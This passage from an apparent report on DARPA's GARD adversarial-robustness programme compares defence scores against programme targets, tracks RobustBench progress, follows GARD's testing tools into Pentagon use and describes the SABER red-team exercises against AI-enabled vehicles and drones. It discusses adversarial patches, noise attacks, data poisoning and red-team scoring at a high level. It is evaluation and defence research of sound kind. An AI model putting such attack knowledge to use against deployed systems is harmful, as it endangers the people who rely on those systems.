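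### Two GARD-funded defences in DARPA's units

Two papers that acknowledge GARD's support give all four accuracies for their defences, measured by the defences' own developers. Segment and Complete masks patches before the image reaches an object detector, and perceptual adversarial training trains a classifier to handle any change that people would not notice. Neither paper reports DFOM or DIBD, so the last two columns are converted from the reported accuracies. The baseline is JPEG compression for Segment and Complete, and adversarial training on faint noise for perceptual adversarial training.

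| Defence and attack | N | P | B | M | DFOM | DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete, attack on the detector alone | 49.0 | 14.4 | 37.2 | 45.0 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Segment and Complete, adaptive attacks | 49.0 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 44.0 | 0.86 | 8.2 |
| Perceptual training, four attacks combined | 94.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 27.8 | 0.29 | 27.8 |
| Perceptual training, faint noise only | 94.8 | 0 | 49.0 | 28.7 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

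In its developers' own tests under adaptive attacks, Segment and Complete exceeded both Phase 2 targets for images, a DFOM of 0.7 and a DIBD of 2. It also exceeded the Phase 3 target for DIBD, but not the Phase 3 DFOM target of 0.95. The paper appeared in 2021, when GARD was scheduled to be in Phase 2, so the defence met that phase's targets on time.

Yet the attack on the detector alone gives a DIBD of only 1.3, which misses the Phase 2 target. Segment and Complete performed almost equally well in both tests, but the DIBD was six times higher under the adaptive attack because that attack defeated the baseline, JPEG compression. Readers who see only the DIBD could easily mistake a weaker baseline for a better defence.

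Against four attacks combined, perceptual training's DIBD was about nine times the Phase 3 target, but its DFOM narrowly missed the Phase 1 target. The baseline had not been trained on three of the four attacks and got only 1% of the images right, so even a modest defence would have had a high DIBD. Against faint noise, which the baseline was designed to resist, perceptual training restored only 59% as much accuracy as the baseline did.

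These values of M are upper limits, since a better attack could reduce them. Even at these limits, neither defence came close to a DFOM of 0.95.

### RobustBench as an outside yardstick

Measuring whether the field as a whole improved requires running the same test on models from different years. RobustBench, a leaderboard of robust image classifiers, is not a GARD evaluation, but it provides such a test for small changes to every pixel. It runs AutoAttack on every listed model, including models older than AutoAttack.

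RobustBench's maintainers list only defences that have usable gradients and that classify without using randomness or running an optimisation loop, according to the copy of their documentation at Ecosyste.ms. They say that defences which break these rules, except those with provable guarantees, often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. The rules exclude most of the defences that AutoAttack would overrate, and they were still in Ecosyste.ms's copies from 2026.

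The maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks as corrections to AutoAttack's, especially when AutoAttack's warnings suggest that it has overestimated a model's robustness.

A question that Carlini wrote to test language models includes the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table as it stood in 2024. In that table, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps.

- The best model from 2019 classified 89.69% of clean images correctly, and 59.53% under attack. Researchers presented it at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, the month in which DARPA planned to start GARD.
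- The best model from 2023 was 93.27% accurate on clean images and 71.07% under attack. Its developers presented it at a conference in November 2023, the last month of Phase 3 on the planned schedule.
- The best model from 2024 in that copy was 69.71% accurate under attack, slightly below the record of the previous year.

The record rose by 11.5 points during the years for which DARPA had planned GARD's three phases. Under attack, the best model of 2019 misclassified about 40% of the images and the best of 2023 about 29%, including images that each model gets wrong without an attack. Nobody had reported an attack that reduced the 2023 model's accuracy more than AutoAttack did.

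Clean accuracy rose at the same time. An undefended model classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so robustness lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points in the 2019 model and by less than 2 in the 2023 model. Neither of DARPA's ratios would reflect this improvement.

### Where the gains came from

The leading models used adversarial training, which researchers knew about before GARD, but on a larger scale. An adversarially trained network usually resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones. More training images narrow the gap, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000.

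The two best models of 2023 each used 50 million additional synthetic images, 1,000 for every original. A diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures, can generate any number of such images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* describes the second-best model. The 2019 model also used extra data, about 500,000 real photographs.

The networks also grew. Both leading models of 2023 used variants of a 70-layer network, while the 2019 model had 28 layers.

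Changes to the network's internal design contributed less at this level. The best model of 2023 used a modified design and scored 71.07%, while the second-best scored 70.69% with a standard network of similar size and the same number of synthetic images. The difference is about 0.4 points, though the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the design because training can differ in other ways.

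DARPA might have rated this method lower than the leaderboard did. It planned to consider the computation needed for training when it judged a defence, and this method trains a large network by repeatedly attacking it on millions of images.

### How RobustBench's results compare with GARD's targets

Converting RobustBench's accuracies into DARPA's ratios requires a few assumptions. The ratios below assume that N is 95% and P is 0%, since faint noise reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to zero. The baseline is the Madry defence, with the 47% accuracy that an audit measured in 2018. These ratios are illustrative, and neither RobustBench nor DARPA has published them.

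| Model | Accuracy under attack | DFOM | DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry defence | 47% | 0.49 | 1 |
| Best of 2019 | 59.53% | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| Best of 2023 | 71.07% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| Phase 1 target for images | | above 0.3 | above 1.3 |
| Phase 2 target for images | | above 0.7 | above 2 |
| Phase 3 target for images | | above 0.95 | above 3 |

Even the Madry defence, which DARPA had offered as an example of a baseline, exceeds the Phase 1 target for DFOM. The best model of 2019 exceeds it by a wide margin but just misses the Phase 1 target for DIBD. By 2023, the best model would have met both Phase 1 targets and the Phase 2 target for DFOM, but not the one for DIBD. It would have missed both targets for Phase 3, which was due to end that year.

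The missed DIBD targets are little evidence of how good the defences were, because the baseline was so strong that a model would need to be more than 94% accurate under attack to exceed a DIBD of 2. The best model of 2023 was less accurate than that on clean images, so it could not have exceeded 2 even if every AutoAttack attempt had failed. No model could exceed a DIBD of 3, which would require an accuracy of more than 141%.

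The missed DFOM target is more informative. A DFOM above 0.95 requires more than 90.25% accuracy under attack. That is possible in principle, but it is 19 points above the best result of 2023, and models published since the 2024 copy have gained only a few points. At 75% accuracy, the DFOM would be only 0.79.

A different baseline could raise or lower the DIBD. The 47% baseline comes from an older attack, and AutoAttack would probably give a lower figure. With a baseline of 44%, the DIBD would be 1.35 for the best model of 2019, enough to pass Phase 1, and 1.62 for the best of 2023. But DARPA also described the baseline as a system with "current methods of defense". If evaluators had used the best model of 2019 as the baseline, the best of 2023 would fail Phase 1 with a DIBD of 1.19, a 19% improvement after four years of work by the whole field.

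Results on ImageNet are similar. The usual limit there is smaller, 4 brightness steps out of 255, because the images are larger and harder to classify robustly. An adversarially trained ResNet-50, an older type of network, is roughly 30% to 35% accurate under such attacks. While GARD was running, researchers reached 47.4% with a newer type called a Swin transformer, and by 2023 about 56% with another called ConvNeXt. It helped to start from a network that already classified ordinary images well.

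If an undefended model is 80% accurate on clean images, 56% accuracy under attack gives a DFOM of 0.70, which equals the Phase 2 target. Compared with a baseline of 30%, the DIBD is 1.9. These figures are rougher than those for CIFAR-10 because the networks differ in size and in accuracy on clean images, but they also fall well short of the Phase 3 targets.

The DFOM of 0.75 does not estimate what the same model would have scored in a GARD scenario, because both comparisons test only faint noise. Neither includes a patch, a second camera, a poisoned training set or a change of colour, and the perceptual training results showed that a model that resists faint noise can do very badly against other changes. CIFAR-10's images are also 32 pixels wide, and DARPA had wanted image datasets at least as large as ImageNet.

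### Patches and sound

Progress against patches is harder to follow because RobustBench has no patch leaderboard. For small patches on CIFAR-10, derandomised smoothing raised certified accuracy from 30.3% to 57.6% in 2020. If a patch could always fool an undefended model that is 95% accurate on clean images, the DFOM would be at least 0.61. Dividing the new certified accuracy by the old one gives 1.9, but this is not a true DIBD, because the older defence's accuracy under real attacks may be higher than its certified accuracy. Derandomised smoothing was much further from the targets on ImageNet, where it certified only 13.9% of images.

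Segment and Complete is the clearest sign that defences against patch attacks on object detectors improved. In its developers' adaptive tests, it restored 86% of the precision lost to the attacks, compared with 12% for adversarial training. No outside audit of that result is known, and few of the defences that independent experts have examined kept their original scores.

For sound, Armory's results describe only the starting point. In ordinary speech recognition, compression made the word error rate worse in all six untargeted tests with a published result for the defended model. When the attacker tried to reverse the meaning of what a speaker had said, it helped more as the noise became fainter:

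| Power of the speech compared with the noise | Transcripts that kept the meaning, no defence | With MP3 compression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 4% | 19% |
| 10,000 times | 43% | 66% |

A GARD audio defence could therefore have helped on one measure but not on the other. Without the evaluators' scores, nobody can tell whether GARD's audio teams improved on compression.

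### How much of the improvement came from GARD?

GARD accounts for at most a small part of the gains on RobustBench. Extra training data, diffusion models and larger networks would very probably have raised the record without the programme. Extra data had already produced the best model of 2019, researchers developed diffusion models to generate pictures rather than to defend classifiers, and larger networks were a general trend.

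The best model of 2023 may be linked to GARD, because its developers worked at Georgia Tech and Intel, which together led one of the programme's defence teams. Whether GARD paid for the model has not been confirmed for this report. If it did, the programme helped produce the leading entry on the table, though the model was only 0.4 points ahead of a rival that used the same amount of synthetic data.

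The pace of progress does not suggest a large effect either, because it did not pick up after GARD began. Accuracy under attack rose by about 12 points between the Madry defence of 2017 and the best model of 2019, then took about four years to rise by a similar amount. This slowdown is not evidence against GARD, since progress may slow as the easier gains run out, and the 47% comes from a different attack.

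Many researchers outside GARD also worked on adversarial examples. More than 3,000 papers on the subject had been published by 2021, while GARD had about 15 partners. A paper that acknowledges the programme may also have had other funding, as the work on perceptual training did. Turek himself credited Google's researchers with part of the work on new algorithms.

The case for GARD is stronger on patches. The papers on derandomised smoothing and Segment and Complete both acknowledge its support, and both report much better results than the earlier defences they were compared with. Patches were also closer to DARPA's original concern with stop signs and tanks than faint noise on small photographs was. But an acknowledgement shows only that GARD helped to pay for the research. The same universities might have done some of it with other money, and there is no similar group of researchers without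 GARD funding to compare them with.

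## What became of GARD's tools, and how does DARPA test robustness now?

GARD produced software as well as research papers. Some of the software went to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon formed in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI. DefenseScoop reported in March 2024 that Matt Turek called the office a natural partner because it can offer shared tools to the whole Defense Department.

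### What the CDAO received

Turek did not list the tools, but a month earlier CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) had included both Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in a table of software for testing AI. The CDAO develops such software through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes testing in the department as fragmented, with separate programmes building tools that might not work together.

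Armory tests models but does not protect them. Some of GARD's defences may have reached the CDAO through ART, but no known public source identifies one that did.

The transfer began in 2023, while GARD was still running. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy*, a plan written for JATIC's leaders, describes how Armory's developers copied the GARD version and changed it radically. They first kept the new version on a closed server because the CDAO had not decided how JATIC should handle open-source software, then published it as armory-library, the successor to the original.

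The original Armory ran a complete test from one configuration file, while armory-library is a set of functions that users call from their own programs. The library works with models and datasets from Hugging Face, a widely used repository. According to the developers' description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, it mainly covers evasion attacks, and support for poisoning was still only planned. Anyone who wants to repeat one of GARD's poisoning tests therefore probably needs the original Armory.

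IBM worked with JATIC on a military version of ART called the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a page that accompanies a 2025 talk. HEART is a selection of ART's methods for the department's test engineers, with guides and an application for people who write little code.

### Are the tools still maintained?

The original Armory has been inactive since early 2024, and its successor has had no known release since summer 2024. ART and HEART were still getting new versions in 2025.

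| Software | Latest release listed | Date of the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Armory, original version | 0.19.2, November 2023 | August 2025 |
| armory-library | 24.6.1, June 2024 | October 2025 |
| ART | 1.20.1, July 2025 | June 2026 |
| HEART | 0.7.0, July 2025 | July 2025 |

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* links one of the original testbed's last versions, from October 2023, to an eighth GARD evaluation. That was the programme's second-to-last month under the planned schedule. Two small fixes followed, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to January 2024.

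Two Six had promised JATIC's other contractors quarterly releases of armory-library. The piwheels package listing *armory-library* shows no releases between June 2024 and October 2025, although the developers were still changing the code in July 2025. Three people had made 73 changes in the preceding year.

There is little public evidence that outsiders use armory-library. Ecosyste.ms recorded 61 downloads in one month in summer 2025. Five people had reported problems or requested features, and at least four of them were Two Six developers. These figures may miss military users, because JATIC has a copy of the software on its own server.

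ART, IBM's toolbox, has a much larger following. By June 2026 it had been downloaded 1.9 million times, including about 27,700 times in the previous 30 days, though some downloads came from automated software checks. ART is older than GARD, so its popularity is weak evidence of the programme's contribution.

ART's users also face maintenance problems. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, an entry in a security database, describes a flaw in one component of ART, in versions up to 1.20.1. The flaw lets a malicious model file run an attacker's code on the computer doing the test. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records that the developers dropped support for an old version of TensorFlow, along with attacks written only for it. Repeating some of GARD's early tests may therefore require an older version of ART, which Armory's containers can supply.

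piwheels' *heart-library* lists twelve releases of HEART between April 2024 and July 2025, so somebody was paying for steady work on it. In July 2026, the CDAO's guidance for people who test AI still directed them to JATIC. But there is no known public account of a particular military system that anyone has tested with Armory, ART or HEART.

### Why DARPA started SABER

In March 2025 DARPA invited proposals for a new programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Its purpose is to build a red team that attacks AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions and measures the effect. US Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian manages the programme.

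The programme's premise, according to DARPA's official page *SABER*, is that the operational security risks of such systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had shown many ways to fool AI, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. On a battlefield, an enemy would first have to get access to the system, and weather and movement could then weaken the attack.

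DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks could do in the field. That is reasonable for the attacks researchers had tested, but an enemy might also interfere when a military system collects data, retrains its models or sends them out to vehicles. A laboratory test on the model's inputs would miss such an attack.

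DARPA also noted that the Defense Department had established methods for testing whether a system withstands hackers before it goes into service, but no equivalent for attacks on AI. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to prospective applicants, Bastian (2025) listed missing tools, procedures, test sites and rules for certifying red teams.

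None of these reasons is an explicit judgement of GARD. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the assessment of such systems had been "overly focused on the model". Much of GARD's testing fits that description, but he did not mention the programme. DARPA had already raised part of this concern in 2019, when it complained that researchers assumed unrealistically powerful attackers.

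When GARD's tools were released, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a related programme would address the military more specifically. It did not name that programme, and SABER was more than three years away, so a connection between the two is unconfirmed.

### The two exercises

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest techniques can assess a battlefield system more effectively than a team without them. The techniques are physical attacks with objects such as patches, attacks on AI models, hacking, and electronic warfare, which interferes with sensors and signals.

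DARPA planned to hire several research teams to develop techniques and another team to combine those techniques in a toolkit. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks with the researchers' help. The vehicles and drones come from "blue teams" that already work on them for DARPA or other parts of the government.

The programme lasts 24 months. The first four are for preparation and the last two for handing over the results, with an exercise of nine months for each type of system in between:

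| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 5–13 | 14–22 |
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical and thermal |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed towards a destination | Share of missions completed |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools to provide a baseline. The new techniques are used from the second experiment onwards.

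This is a weak test of the hypothesis. By the ninth month the red team will already have attacked the same type of vehicle three times, so it might do better through practice alone. Comparing it with a second team that returned just as often without the new tools would separate the effect of the tools from that of practice, but the published plan does not include a second team.

The red team starts without passwords, hidden access or a copy of the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". The FAQ does not define "hidden-box", but it probably means that the attacker can neither see nor query the model, like the "blind" attacker in GARD's solicitation.

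The red team's attack has to work through the AI. For example, the team may hack into a system to corrupt its model's inputs, but it may not take over the steering directly. Language models are out of scope because DARPA expects simpler models that recognise and classify to be common in military systems sooner.

Bastian chose a ground vehicle and a drone because they differ in viewpoint, movement and sensors. He argued that techniques developed on both should carry over to new systems, though two systems are a small sample for such a general conclusion. He eventually wants a software agent that analyses a description of a system and recommends which attacks to try on it.

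DARPA told SABER applicants to plan for a start in early November 2025. On that schedule, the first exercise would run from March to November 2026, with three of its four experiments finished by the end of August. The actual start may have been later. In February 2026, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the defence company and said more awards might follow. As of October 2026, SABER has no known public results, and it is unconfirmed whether any experiment has taken place.

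### How SABER scores an attack

SABER's measure is called AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three weights θ add up to 1, and DARPA may change them between exercises. A red team gets a higher score if its attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less.

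The targets are to exceed the baseline by 10% in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth. In Bastian's presentation, only the 20% target is a formal requirement, and the other two are goals.

Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h, and in the first experiment the red team slows it to 14 km/h, so P = 0.7. If T = 0.5, C = 0.6 and the weights are equal, then

ARTE = 3 / (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.6) = 1.67

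The goal for the ninth month is 40% higher, or 2.33. If time and cost stay the same, the team has to slow the vehicle to about 3.7 km/h. If the team halves both time and cost, it scores 3 / (0.7 + 0.25 + 0.3) = 2.4 and meets the goal with the vehicle still moving at 14 km/h. That may be a real improvement, since an enemy would value a cheap, fast attack, but the score alone does not show whether the team slowed the vehicle or reduced time and cost.

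Equal weights would even reward making no attack, which gives an ARTE of 3 because P is 1 while T and C are 0. DARPA can avoid this by giving performance most of the weight. With θ_P = 0.8 and the rest divided equally, making no attack scores 1.25 and the attack from the first experiment scores 1.49.

Bastian called the inverse, 1 / ARTE, a proxy for operational security risk. But the inverse falls as attacks become more damaging, faster and cheaper, so a low value would have to mean high risk.

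### GARD and SABER compared

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Accuracy that a defence restores | Performance that an attack takes away, and the attack's time and cost |
| What is tested | Models, mostly on recorded or simulated data | Whole vehicles and drones, with the systems that train their models |
| Who attacks | Evaluators separate from the defence teams | A red team of government specialists and hired researchers |
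| New attack methods | Excluded by the solicitation | A "heavy focus" |
| Success | A defence scores above fixed values | The red team becomes more effective |
| Openness | Public papers, software and data | Partly secret, with DARPA's approval needed to publish |

The largest change is in what attackers may do. In 2021 DARPA still described Armory as a way to test defences against "known attacks", whereas SABER's red team can study one system for nine months and invent attacks tailored to it. This gives the team a better chance of finding a weakness that standard attacks miss.

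SABER also gives attackers more reason to try hard. A weak attack made a GARD defence look good, but a SABER red team that attacks weakly lowers its own score. The team can still benefit from a poor result in the first experiment, because it makes all the later targets easier. The government team both attacks and evaluates the exercises, so SABER lacks GARD's separation between assessors and those they assess.

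SABER also has no target for robustness. Asked whether the programme wanted defences, DARPA replied that it "is not interested in defense". The red team will tell the blue teams what it found, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. SABER could therefore meet every target without making the vehicles any less vulnerable. Its products are knowledge of their weaknesses and a toolkit that DARPA hopes to pass to the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and an Army office for simulation and training.

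Outsiders will probably learn less from SABER than from GARD, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and publishing weaknesses in military vehicles would help an enemy. Anyone can still download Armory and rerun a GARD test, but nobody outside the programme will be able to check an ARTE score this way.
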